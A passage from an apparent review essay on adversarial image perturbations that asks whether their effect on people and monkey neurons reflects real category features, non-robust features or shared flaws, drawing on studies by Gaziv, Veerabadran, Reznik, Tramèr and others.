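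Nakkiran also built a toy problem in which a flaw arises even though the data contain no non-robust features, in the common-sense meaning of the term. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A good classifier would withstand a change of nearly half the brightness range in every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a shift of 0.5% of the range. The same network was robust early in training. It became fragile as it memorised the mislabelled pictures, which required a very irregular boundary between the two classes.

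In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist and say they never claimed that useful features explain every adversarial example. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and features, because new networks learned nothing from the perturbations that no longer transferred.

### Measuring how far retrained copies move

Crawford and colleagues score each perturbation by its effect on their four retrained copies of the attacked network. They average the copies' output probabilities and compare this average for the original and the perturbed picture:

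score = JS(original, perturbed) / typical JS between real photographs of the two categories

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 for a cat perturbed towards "dog" means the copies' answers changed as much as they would between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means the copies' answers hardly changed, so the perturbation exploited something peculiar to the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues call these cases "adversarial bugs" and note that there is probably a continuous range between the extremes.

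The table shows how common low scores were among successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks.

| ε | Standard network: scores below 0.10 | Robust network: scores below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

Perturbations specific to one network are therefore common when ε is very small and rare when it is larger. A larger ε lets the attack change patterns that all the copies respond to, and these patterns strongly influence the gradient. The robust network needs larger perturbations before this happens. Crawford and colleagues found the same trend with photographs of house numbers.

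They also tested how fragile the two kinds of perturbation are. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures, and they then made the same kinds of changes to perturbed pictures at ε = 16. Ordinary perturbations kept their target label in 95.1% of cases. Those made with Nakkiran's method kept it in only 3.9%, and in 85.7% of cases the network went back to the original picture's label.

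The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Crawford and colleagues trained some networks to keep their error low when their weights changed slightly. This removed many of the network-specific weaknesses, cutting the share of scores below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2% at ε = 3. But it did not make the shared patterns any more robust. The smallest perturbation that changed them stayed at about 3 levels, compared with 13 for a robust network.

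### What an ensemble filters out

These results make it unlikely that people respond to flaws peculiar to one network. A retrained copy has the same design, training photographs and task as the original, and differs only in its random starting point and the randomness during training. If a perturbation does not affect the copy, there is little reason to expect it to affect a human brain, which differs from the original in all these respects.

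The attacks used in the human experiments had to fool six or ten networks at once, which also selects against network-specific perturbations. The 2023 attack had to work on rotated, shrunken and shifted pictures too, and Crawford and colleagues found that network-specific perturbations rarely survive such changes.

The filter is imperfect because an attack could fool ten networks by combining ten unrelated patterns, one for each. If each pattern needs an ℓ2 size of d and all are at right angles to one another, the combination has a size of d√10, or about 3.2d. A single pattern that fools all ten needs only d, so the optimisation favours it, but a limit as large as ε = 32 leaves room for both. The high success rates on unseen networks show that much of the perturbation was not network-specific. The rest may have cluttered the picture without pushing people towards the target.

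An experiment that didn't use an ensemble fits this argument. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Perturbations from a single standard network did not push their answers towards the target, even when they were equivalent in size to changing every pixel value by about 20 levels. The experiment could still have missed a bias as small as the one found in another 2023 study, because it didn't ask people to compare two versions of the same photograph.

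Robust networks have individual weaknesses too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network's agreement with people was 48.6% to 51.3% on pictures aimed at that network, where chance was 50%, and 64.6% to 72.0% on pictures aimed at other networks. The attack therefore mostly found errors that neither people nor other networks made.

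These pictures were generated rather than made by slightly perturbing photographs, so they don't measure transfer in the usual sense. But they show how much an attack can exploit one network's peculiarities, even when that network is robust.

### Weaknesses that would pass the filter

An ensemble removes what its networks don't share, but it can't separate shared features from shared defects. If the imagined checkerboard triggered the fur filters in all ten networks, it would fool them all and could sway people too. Crawford and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because a fault common to all the copies would also produce a high score.

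Similar data could produce a shared defect. In Nakkiran's toy problem, the fragility came from wrong labels, and two networks that memorised the same wrong labels might become fragile in related directions, though Nakkiran did not test this. Wrong labels probably wouldn't give networks a flaw they share with people, because people don't learn to see by memorising the labels in ImageNet. But people and the networks are both exposed to natural scenes, and both use categories that people invented.

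Similar processing is a more plausible source of a shared flaw, since people and machines could both use filters that respond to the wrong patterns. The 2023 experiments count somewhat against this, because perturbations from self-attention networks swayed people about as much as those from convolutional networks. If the flaw depended on filters like those of the visual cortex, the perturbations from convolutional networks should have swayed people more. However, the effect was only one or two percentage points, so any difference could have been too small to detect.

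The relabelling test offers better evidence. If the checkerboard were the main reason perturbations towards "cat" transferred, a new network trained on them could learn to associate the checkerboard with the label "cat", but this wouldn't help it recognise cats in real photographs. Some perturbations should then transfer well even though networks learn almost nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues found that the more the networks learned, the better the perturbations transferred, and they report that Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations fit the same trend.

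This makes it unlikely that a shared defect explains most transfer between networks. It doesn't rule out a defect as the cause of the human effect, because that effect is so much smaller. A perturbation may contain many predictive patterns that networks use and people ignore, and a small component that misleads both. The predictive patterns would determine the result of the relabelling test, while the misleading component could shift people's choices from 50% to 52%. The shared-flaw view is therefore compatible with these results only if the flaw accounts for a small part of the perturbation's effect, and the network experiments give no positive evidence that it does.

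### Attacks on visual neurons

Researchers can test the idea more directly in monkeys by recording how neurons respond to a perturbation, without relying on a forced choice. Most of these studies record from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps monkeys and people recognise objects.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to alter pictures of human faces so that people would see monkey faces and monkey neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces. They also tried to turn noise patterns into human faces. One of their methods was an ensemble attack on 14 networks, similar to the one from 2018. Others blended in a real face of the target type, used a network trained to translate one type of face into the other, or used a network fitted to recordings from 22 monkey neurons.

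Two monkeys saw the pictures for 100 milliseconds, and a classifier labeled their neurons' responses "human" or "monkey". It was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. With the strongest perturbations, which had a root-mean-square size of about 28 levels, the translation network succeeded in turning human faces into monkey faces on 21% of pictures. The best method based on the fitted network succeeded on 19%, and blending with an aligned monkey face on 16%. Aligned blending reached 69% in the opposite direction. The ensemble attack was "essentially ineffective" for both neurons and people, who saw each picture for 1.5 seconds.

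If standard networks and primates shared a serious flaw, the ensemble attack should have done much better. The methods that worked drew on real faces of the target type or on recordings from the neurons themselves, which fits the category-feature view. But a picture counted as a success only if its category changed, so the study could easily have missed a bias of two percentage points. The neural results are also complicated by a control in which the researchers flipped the translation network's changes upside down. The success rate was still 16%, not reliably lower than the 21% for the unflipped changes. The researchers suspect that the flipped changes still contained features of monkey faces.

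Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, found that neurons can be much more sensitive than this suggests. They recorded from 21 sites in one monkey, each of which picked up a small group of neurons, and measured each site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = (1/σ) · average over x of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

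Here r is the site's response, and σ is how much that response varies across ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with network units.

The researchers found the perturbations by starting with a robust network as a model of the sites. They attacked the model, showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures, and refitted the model to the recorded responses, repeating this cycle over six days. The effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days and was much larger than that of random noise of the same size.

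The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The sensitivity measured in the monkey is a minimum, because the researchers had the exact weights of the networks but only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons. With a better model, they might have found perturbations that changed the neurons' responses more.

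Guo and colleagues then chose pictures from the category to which a site normally responded least, such as dogs, and perturbed them to increase its response. On average, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 4 raised the response to the level for the category to which the site normally responded most. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of this size changes each colour value by less than 3 levels. At a size of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the category that normally drew the strongest response. Yet the perturbed pictures usually didn't look like members of that category.

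The closest thing to direct evidence for the shared-flaw view comes from a study of monkey neurons. A neuron that normally prefers one category responded even more strongly to a slightly altered picture from another, though the picture showed no obvious sign of the preferred category. Artificial neural networks have the same weakness, and the researchers used one to find it in the monkey.

Still, the result shows sensitivity, not a flaw. A site's favourite category only summarises its responses to ordinary pictures. If a site responds to some curve or texture that is common in photographs of one category, a perturbation that adds this pattern to a picture of a dog will excite it, and the response will be accurate. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that category preference poorly describes what such a neuron does. The monkey only had to keep its gaze still, so the experiment also doesn't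 show that it mistook the dog for anything else. The brain recognises objects using many neurons together, so a perturbation designed to excite one site may have little effect on recognition.

Later studies extend the finding from sensitivity to control, using networks to design images that produce a chosen neural response. According to Reznik and colleagues' summary, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) found that images designed with robust networks affect the primate cortex, and Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found stronger control with robust networks than with standard ones. This advantage is hard to explain by a defect that people share specifically with standard networks. It fits the idea that robust networks have learned patterns closer to those that primates use, but those patterns could include weaknesses as well as real features. Reznik and colleagues add that an effect can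 transfer between systems that correspond only in part, so transfer doesn't show that the systems draw the same category boundaries.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo argued in 2023 that small perturbations can completely change even robust networks' answers, so if those networks match human sensitivity, people must have undetected "bugs" too. Their experiments then found that perturbations from robust networks strongly affect people. But they also suggest that the bugs could serve as "features" for steering perception, so the choice of word settles little about whether a small change sways a viewer by exploiting a defect or by adding a very efficient sign of the target.

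Human vision may also have weaknesses that can't be found using current networks. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each visual system could have its own adversarial examples, which remain hidden because researchers can't optimise a picture directly against a person's brain. Elsayed and colleagues likewise allow that people with unlimited viewing time could still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that can't be found using networks. Networks would not share these weaknesses, so the weaknesses could not explain why perturbations computed on networks sway people.

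## Whether visible category content predicts the effect on people

The three views differ on which perturbations should sway people most. If people respond to added category features, a perturbation towards "cat" should work better when it contains clearer fur or a better-placed ear. If they respond to non-robust features, a perturbation with nothing recognisable in it could work just as well. On the shared-flaw view, recognisable content shouldn't matter.

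The experiments in this section compared perturbations that differed in recognisable content mostly because they came from different kinds of network. None of the experiments varied that content on its own.

### Standard and robust networks in the same task

Gaziv and colleagues computed each perturbation on one of four networks that shared the ResNet50 design. One was a standard network, and the other three were robust networks, trained on perturbations with ℓ2 sizes of up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively. The perturbation only had to push the network away from the correct answer in one experiment, but had to make the network output a chosen target category in the other.

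The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, and participants then chose from nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers also showed plain circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered carelessly, and used that estimate to correct the results.

The most effective perturbations came from the robust network trained at size 3. At an ℓ2 size of 30, people gave an answer other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations had a target category, people chose it 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network did not make people more likely to choose the target.

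People misclassified 11.6% of unaltered pictures, according to the supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, people would choose the target category about 1.5% of the time. The robust network's perturbations raised that rate to 60%, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among nine answers.

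Image damage can't explain such a result. If the perturbations had only ruined the pictures, people would have guessed, choosing the target about 11% of the time. Random noise with an ℓ2 size of 30 also did little harm, with people making errors on 13.4% of the pictures.

At an ℓ2 size of 20, the robust networks' perturbations changed about as many answers when people saw the picture for 800 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200. These perturbations had probably changed what the picture appeared to show, because a faint hint should have less influence when people have longer to look at the original object.

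Perturbations from robust networks are easier for people to understand than those from standard networks, and they had by far the larger effect, as the category-feature view predicts. But robust and standard networks differ in many ways, and Gaziv and colleagues did not measure how much recognisable content each perturbation contained. Perturbations from robust networks could also contain more patterns that affect people but that people can't name.

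People can choose the target category without seeing a convincing picture of it. When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although the images for some categories often looked unconvincing. With no other object in the picture, a poor likeness may be enough for people to pick the target from nine options.

### One scale for the sizes

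Gaziv and colleagues measured ℓ2 size with pixel values running from 0 to 1, so their figure of 30 is not comparable with an ε of 16 or 32. We can convert an ℓ2 size into an average change per number in the image:

average change = 255 · ‖δ‖₂ / √n

The average here is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large changes. Each picture measured 224 by 224 pixels and contained 150,528 numbers, so √n is about 388.

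| Change to the picture | Average change per number, on the 0 to 255 scale | ℓ2 size on a 224 by 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | At most 2 | At most 3 |
| ε = 16 | At most 16 | At most 24 |
| ℓ2 size of 20 | 13 | 20 |
| ℓ2 size of 30 | 20 | 30 |
| ε = 32 | At most 32 | At most 49 |
| Swapping one photograph for another (typical) | 85 | 130 |

A perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 30 is therefore larger than any perturbation can be at ε = 16, the highest limit in the 2023 experiments with pairs of pictures. It can also be much more concentrated, because the ℓ2 measure limits only the total change. If the whole perturbation falls on a tenth of the numbers, each can change by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw an eye or a stripe. At ε = 16, no number can change by more than 16 levels.

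The 60% from this study and the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found at ε = 2 thus come from attacks of very different strengths. Perturbation size doesn't explain the gap between robust and standard networks, though, because Gaziv and colleagues used the same sizes for both. The 2018 experiment also allowed a larger average change, at ε = 32, and showed its pictures for only about a third as long. Its perturbations came from ten standard networks and raised the error rate by just 4 to 9 points over the flipped control.

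### Why blending in a real photograph failed

If the amount of target content were all that mattered, the surest method would be to add a real cat. Gaziv and colleagues tried this as a comparison. They blended each photograph with a randomly chosen photograph from the target category and kept the total change within the same ℓ2 limit:

blend = x + a · (t − x)

Here x is the original photograph, t is the photograph from the target category, and a is the strength of the blend. Two photographs are typically about 130 apart, so at a size of 30, a is about 30/130, or 0.23. The resulting image is 77% original and 23% target, with the whole cat faintly visible. People chose the target at the baseline rate for every size up to 30.

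A blend is likely to be inefficient because much of the change goes into the background and overall brightness, which tell people little about the category. The cat's ear may also land on the grass beside the dog, where it looks like a smudge. An attack on a robust network makes only changes that affect the network's answer, and it can use what is already in the picture by reshaping the dog's ear into a cat's.

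The researchers saw signs of this when they aimed single perturbations at two categories at once, such as frog and bird. The attack combined features of both within the picture instead of simply placing them in different areas. People often recognised both categories.

The category-feature view therefore needs amending, because added features sway people when they fit the picture, and the amount of target content predicts the effect poorly. The weaker effect of the mirrored perturbations in 2023 is consistent with this. The amended view is harder to distinguish from its rivals, because non-robust patterns also seem to depend on their surroundings.

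### A null result beside a small bias

In the earlier experiments, perturbations from standard networks did bias people. The standard network's failure is compatible with that result because the tasks differ greatly in how well they can detect a small effect.

In the nine-way task, people can plainly see the original object and choose its name, so the perturbation has to outweigh that object to change their answer. The picture pairs from 2023 and the "false" condition that Elsayed and colleagues used removed this obstacle.

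In Experiment 4, about 56% of choices matched the perturbation. Under the signal-and-noise model used earlier, that corresponds to a push of 0.15 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the same push would raise the rate of a wrong answer that people give 1.5% of the time to about 2.1%. The researchers would need around 3,000 answers in each condition for this difference to reach twice its standard error. In the two-picture task, the difference between 56% and 50% reaches that level with about 280 answers.

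Gaziv and colleagues also used a single network rather than an ensemble, so much of each perturbation may affect only that network. Their pictures were smaller, covering about 6 degrees of the visual field compared with 14 in the 2018 study, which makes fine speckle harder to see. Their perturbations were larger, however, which should have made an effect easier to find.

So the null result is compatible with a bias of a few percentage points in a sensitive task, but it rules out a large effect from this kind of perturbation. The relabelling tests showed that perturbations from a single standard network contain many patterns that help a new network recognise real categories. At an average change of 20 levels, those patterns didn't measurably alter what people reported seeing. People may therefore use these non-robust features slightly, but they can't rely on them much.

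The comparison is weaker evidence against that view than it first appears, because whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on the size of the attack. A robust network trained at an ℓ2 size of 3 withstands changes that average about 2 levels. Attacks of size 30 reverse its answers too, so the features it relies on are non-robust at that size, even if people can name them. The experiment is good evidence that people give little weight to patterns that fail under tiny changes, but it doesn't show that everything people use survives large ones.

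The null result is also evidence that people don't share a serious flaw with standard networks, since an attack on such a network should have exploited the flaw. The 60% result doesn't rule out a flaw that people share with robust networks. But if the perturbed pictures contain recognisable signs of the target, those signs are a simpler explanation for people's answers.

### Which of two "cat-like" pictures people prefer

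Like robust networks, some standard networks produce perturbations with visible structure. In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues compared two groups of standard networks, convolutional and self-attention. Perturbations from each group had already swayed people in separate tests. They trained both groups on the same photographs and matched their accuracy, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

On each trial, the researchers showed participants two versions of one photograph, both perturbed at ε = 16 towards the same category. One perturbation came from the convolutional networks and the other from the self-attention networks. The 396 participants chose which version looked more like the target category, which was cat, dog, bird or bottle. They chose the self-attention version on about 60 to 63% of trials.

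The self-attention perturbations appeared to have more structure, with changes that followed the edges of objects in the photograph. To measure this, the researchers applied a filter that smooths away speckle but preserves strong edges, then ran a standard edge detector and counted the edge elements. The self-attention perturbations contained reliably more edge elements.

The self-attention networks also relied somewhat more on shape. The researchers tested this with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The shape bias, which measures how much a network relies on shape when the two conflict, was 46.9% for the self-attention networks and 41.7% for the convolutional ones. People rely heavily on shape, so this difference could plausibly explain their preference.

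Within individual pairs, however, edge strength predicted people's choices poorly. The rank correlation between the difference in edge strength and people's preference was 0.16 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25), so edge strength accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in the rankings (0.16 squared). An unseen network's response predicted choices about as weakly in Experiments 2 to 4.

The low correlation probably isn't due to too few answers. The reported statistics suggest about 415 pairs of pictures. With 396 people answering 96 scored questions each, roughly 90 people would have judged each pair, so the measured preference for each pair is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. That could lower the measured correlation somewhat, but it isn't enough to hide a strong relationship.

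A better explanation is that an edge count measures category content only crudely. It counts the outline of a cat's ear, a random scratch and a sharper rim on the original vase in the same way, and it misses features without strong edges, such as soft fur or a change of colour. The correlation shows that people respond slightly to added structure, but it doesn't show whether that structure has to belong to the target category.

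### A preference that may have little to do with cats

Experiment 5 also may not measure cat-likeness at all. In the separate tests, the matching rates of 51.5% for convolutional perturbations and 52.5% for self-attention ones correspond to shifts of about 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations, so a direct comparison should favour the self-attention version by only about 0.025 standard deviations, or 51% of choices.

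The actual preference was 60 to 63%, which corresponds to a push at least ten times as large. The separate tests may have included smaller perturbations than Experiment 5. That would explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it, because the bias grew only moderately with ε in the earlier experiments.

People may have favoured the picture with more structure, whatever the question. Experiment 4 cancelled out this preference by asking about both targets for the same pair. Experiment 5 did not, because both pictures had the same target and people answered only one question about them. Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable difference in brightness or contrast between the two kinds of picture, but that check doesn't cover edges or structure.

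The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking some participants which picture looked more like a truck when both perturbations aimed at "cat". If people still chose the self-attention version, they would be responding to something other than signs of a cat. Without that test, Experiment 5 gives the category-feature view only modest support and is also compatible with people using unnamed patterns that follow edges, or with an edge-related flaw.

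### Noticeable changes and effective ones

Veerabadran and colleagues also checked whether more noticeable perturbations had larger effects. A texture added to a clear sky, for example, can be easier to notice than the same amount of change in a tangle of leaves. They measured noticeability with MS-SSIM, a similarity index that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures at several scales. They found no credible evidence that people were more sensitive to the more noticeable perturbations.

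The two analyses measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the edge result. A strong texture in the sky lowers the similarity index even if it contains nothing cat-like, while a slight change to the rim of a vase barely affects the index but could make the shape more cat-like. The findings would be consistent if people responded more to where and how the picture changed than to how much.

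The result counts against both the idea that people just chose the picture that looked most altered and the idea that an added feature has to stand out to sway them. If either were true, noticeable perturbations should have had the largest effects. The result is still consistent with a category feature that works without attracting attention, a non-robust feature, or a flaw shared with machines.

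The analysis detected no relationship, which is weaker than showing that none exists. The effect on people did grow with ε, and a larger ε makes a perturbation more noticeable, so the analysis can't mean that visibility is irrelevant at every size. At most, it suggests that a perturbation's visibility does not determine how well it works.

### Robust networks that people disagree with

The results from robust networks suggest that such a network might be a guide to what people see. If it responds strongly to a perturbation towards "cat", the perturbation would presumably contain what people count as a cat. Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks and people agree in this way, using the generated pictures described earlier, to which robust networks respond differently from one another.

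They took two networks, f and g, and assigned a different category to each, such as "lion" for f and "race car" for g. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

−log P_f(lion | x) − log P_g(race car | x)

The sum is small only when both networks are confident in their assigned categories. The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator trained on photographs, so the results contained object-like forms instead of speckle. The researchers used four robust networks and eight categories of animals and vehicles. For each picture, ten people chose between the two assigned categories.

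Each network agreed with people only about half the time on the pictures aimed at it. An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The pictures were therefore fairly clear to people, even though no network could predict their answers.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks always give different answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average match rate across all the networks has to be about 50%. But one network could have done much better while the others did worse. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, with a realistic amount of disagreement between individuals, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices. None of the four real networks matched people's choices much more often than the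 others.

People's uncertainty doesn't explain the result either. On pictures where all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. On trials where a person felt certain, the networks agreed with that person between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time, while other people's majority answers predicted those choices more than 92% of the time.

The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures, so the design did not fix their average. These networks agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, a network matched an individual person on 67.3% of pictures, while two people matched each other on 81.3%. The networks share a good deal with people, but they differ from a typical person much more than another person does.

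The more robust networks in this group weren't reliably closer to people. With only 17 networks, all among the most robust available, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, it gives no reason to expect more training of the same kind to close the gap.

### Why transfer doesn't show shared boundaries

A category boundary separates the pictures that a person or network puts in one category from those put in another. One perturbation can move a picture across both a network's boundary and a person's even if the two boundaries are in different places, as a simple geometrical example shows.

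Suppose a network and a person have flat boundaries between "dog" and "cat" at the same distance from a photograph of a dog, and the shortest routes to them are 60 degrees apart. As with the two classifiers discussed earlier, the smallest perturbation that reaches the network's boundary covers only cos 60°, or half, of the distance to the person's. A perturbation in the same direction but more than twice as large crosses both boundaries, so the attack transfers.

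The boundaries themselves are still 60 degrees apart. Near where they meet, the network and the person will disagree about every picture that lies between the boundaries. If pictures are spread evenly in all directions around that point, they will disagree about 60/180, or a third, of them. Someone who selected only those pictures could run an experiment in which the network and the person disagreed every time.

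As in the example, Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed about twice as large a perturbation as a second robust network of the same type to be disrupted as much. This result shows that strong transfer and frequent disagreement can occur together. It doesn't mean that the angle is 60 degrees, because real boundaries aren't flat and people's answers are noisy.

Reznik and colleagues' robust networks learned to keep the same answer when each pixel value in a photograph changed by up to 4 levels. This training keeps the boundary between categories away from ordinary photographs but doesn't specify where it should lie farther out. The researchers give this as a reason that two networks, or a network and a person, can have quite different boundaries while meeting the requirement equally well.

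The two studies used different kinds of robust network, which limits how directly their results can be compared. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with an ℓ2 limit, and found that ℓ∞-trained networks were significantly less effective at steering people. The networks that sway people best might therefore agree with people more than the four networks Reznik and colleagues targeted do.

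Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied a robust ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3, like the most effective one in the 2023 study. They took the opposite approach and looked for large image changes that have little effect on the network's output. They started with an image that strongly activated the output for one category, such as "cup", and searched for images that kept this output active but differed as much as possible from the first image at a chosen stage of processing. Twenty-five people then tried to identify the resulting images, choosing from twelve categories.

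When the search maximised differences in the pixels, people recognised the robust network's images better than a standard network's. When it maximised differences in a deep layer, the robust network's images became much harder to recognise, while the standard network's became easier. So even this type of robust network can treat an image as a good example of a category that people have trouble seeing in it.

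The finding that perturbations from robust networks sway people still stands, but these disagreements weaken the inference from it to the category-feature view, because a robust network can assign an image to a category even when the image contains no signs of that category that people recognise. The disagreements give little support to the shared-flaw view either. When people confidently see a race car and a network classifies the image as a lion with high confidence, people don't share the network's error. The evidence about non-robust features is indirect, since neither study tested whether the patterns behind the networks' classifications also predict the category in ordinary photographs.

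## Whether the results show adversarial vulnerability in people

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake, a wording they take from OpenAI's 2017 article. To apply this definition to people, we need to know which of their answers are mistakes. When someone says which of two altered omelettes looks more like a cat, it isn't obvious that either answer could be a mistake.

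### The unhurried viewer as the standard

Elsayed and colleagues add two points to the definition. First, an adversarial example doesn't have to make a model disagree with people. If it did, nobody could make one for people, because human judgement would be correct by definition. They draw a comparison with deciding whether a number is prime. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone says, and people in a hurry would often get it wrong. Second, the change doesn't have to be imperceptible, because a perturbation that makes someone see a different category has changed what that person perceives.

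Zhou and Firestone used "adversarial" differently from Elsayed and colleagues. They wrote in 2018 that an image is adversarial partly because we assume a human would not classify it as the machine does, though they added that the definition was not fully settled. On their usage, an image is less adversarial than it seemed if people agree with the fooled network, whereas Elsayed and colleagues' usage allows that the same agreement may show the image has fooled people too.

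The correct label for a picture can't be calculated like the answer to an arithmetic problem. Elsayed and colleagues concede that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of a real scene, and that its true category is hard to determine. They therefore treat the label people give the clean photograph as correct, and assume that a small perturbation doesn't change it.

They support this assumption by noting that a viewer with no time limit would generally still give the perturbed picture its original label. Someone who says "dog" after a glimpse and "cat" after a proper look was wrong the first time by their own later judgement. This argument works well for brief viewing because it compares people with themselves under better conditions. It can't show that an unhurried viewer is mistaken, because no other viewer is better placed to judge. Elsayed and colleagues accept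 that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

### When unhurried viewers are affected too

That problem arose in the untimed cat and dog test, where people made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. We could keep the standard by treating the majority answer for each picture as correct, since about 86% of answers to the adversarial pictures still named the original animal. But the 86% is an average across pictures. The extra errors could be spread thinly over all the pictures, or they could come from about one picture in twenty that nearly everyone called by the other name. In the second case, the majority rule would imply that those few pictures had changed category and that the people who gave the new answer were right.

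*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes images of this kind. The researchers attacked their best robust network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and ran a small human study on the images that fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer suits roughly 10% of attacked images. They call these images invalid and argue that robustness tests shouldn't count a network's answers to them as errors. Yet in a caption they present such images as evidence of "brittleness in human visual perception". These descriptions conflict, because people who reject the label "horse" are right if it no longer suits the image, and have been fooled along with the network only if it still does.

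Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, suggests that some attacks we call successful may have altered the features that both people and networks use to classify images. He attacked a defended network that combines predictions from many of its layers. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images, perturbed at ε = 8, that had fooled it, one changed from "house" to "road" and the other from "sea" to "mountain". Choosing from a limited set of categories, the audience mostly agreed with the network.

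Two images could refute the claim that a perturbation of this size never changes what people see, because one counterexample is enough. But we would need to know that people given the same list call the unaltered pictures "house" and "sea". Fort doesn't report such a check, or the size of the audience, the number of votes or the list of categories. People choosing from a short list can agree just by eliminating the other options, as Dujmović and colleagues found when they replaced random alternatives with competing ones.

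The demonstration also doesn't show how often this happens. Fort says it was not infrequent but gives no rate. If only one successful attack in a hundred looked like its target, someone who searched through a few hundred could easily find two good examples.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied cases where the original label clearly stops being correct. They imagine an oracle, O, that gives every image its true label or puts it in a "garbage class" if no label applies. A network f makes a mistake on an image x* whenever

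f(x*) ≠ O(x*)

An ordinary adversarial example changes a network's answer without changing the image's true label. Adversarial vulnerability also includes the opposite failure, in which the true label changes but the network keeps its old answer. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance adversarial example.

The researchers made examples of the second kind from handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 102 levels, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

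The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee: for at least 87% of ordinary test digits, no alteration of up to 102 levels could change its correct answer. But on the altered digits, it agreed with people on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was sound, but it assumed that the original label would still be correct after the change.

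A change of 102 levels to a simple digit is very different from a change of 2 levels to a photograph. But a small ε doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its category. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16 levels made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, while random changes of the same size were meaningless to people.

They also prove that a better measure of distance can't solve the problem. Suppose some measure always put a picture closer to every picture of its own category than to any picture of another. We could then correctly label any new picture by taking one labelled example of each category and finding the nearest. Building such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, so no size limit can replace the judgement of someone who looks at the picture.

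For most pictures in the human experiments, that judgement favours the original category. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when naming single pictures at ε = 16, and they think it unlikely that their smallest perturbations turned a picture into a real example of the target. The objection that the true category changed may apply to unusual pictures and to large perturbations from robust networks, but such a change doesn't explain the slight bias at ε = 2.

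### Keeping the original label whatever happens

A different way out would be to treat the clean photograph's label as correct however much anyone alters the image. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, provides a useful test of this rule. His attack makes a large, visible change to a picture while keeping the network's original answer:

D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

Here D is the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′, ε_l is the *minimum* size of the change, and y is the original label. This reverses the usual attack, which limits the size of the change and tries to alter the answer.

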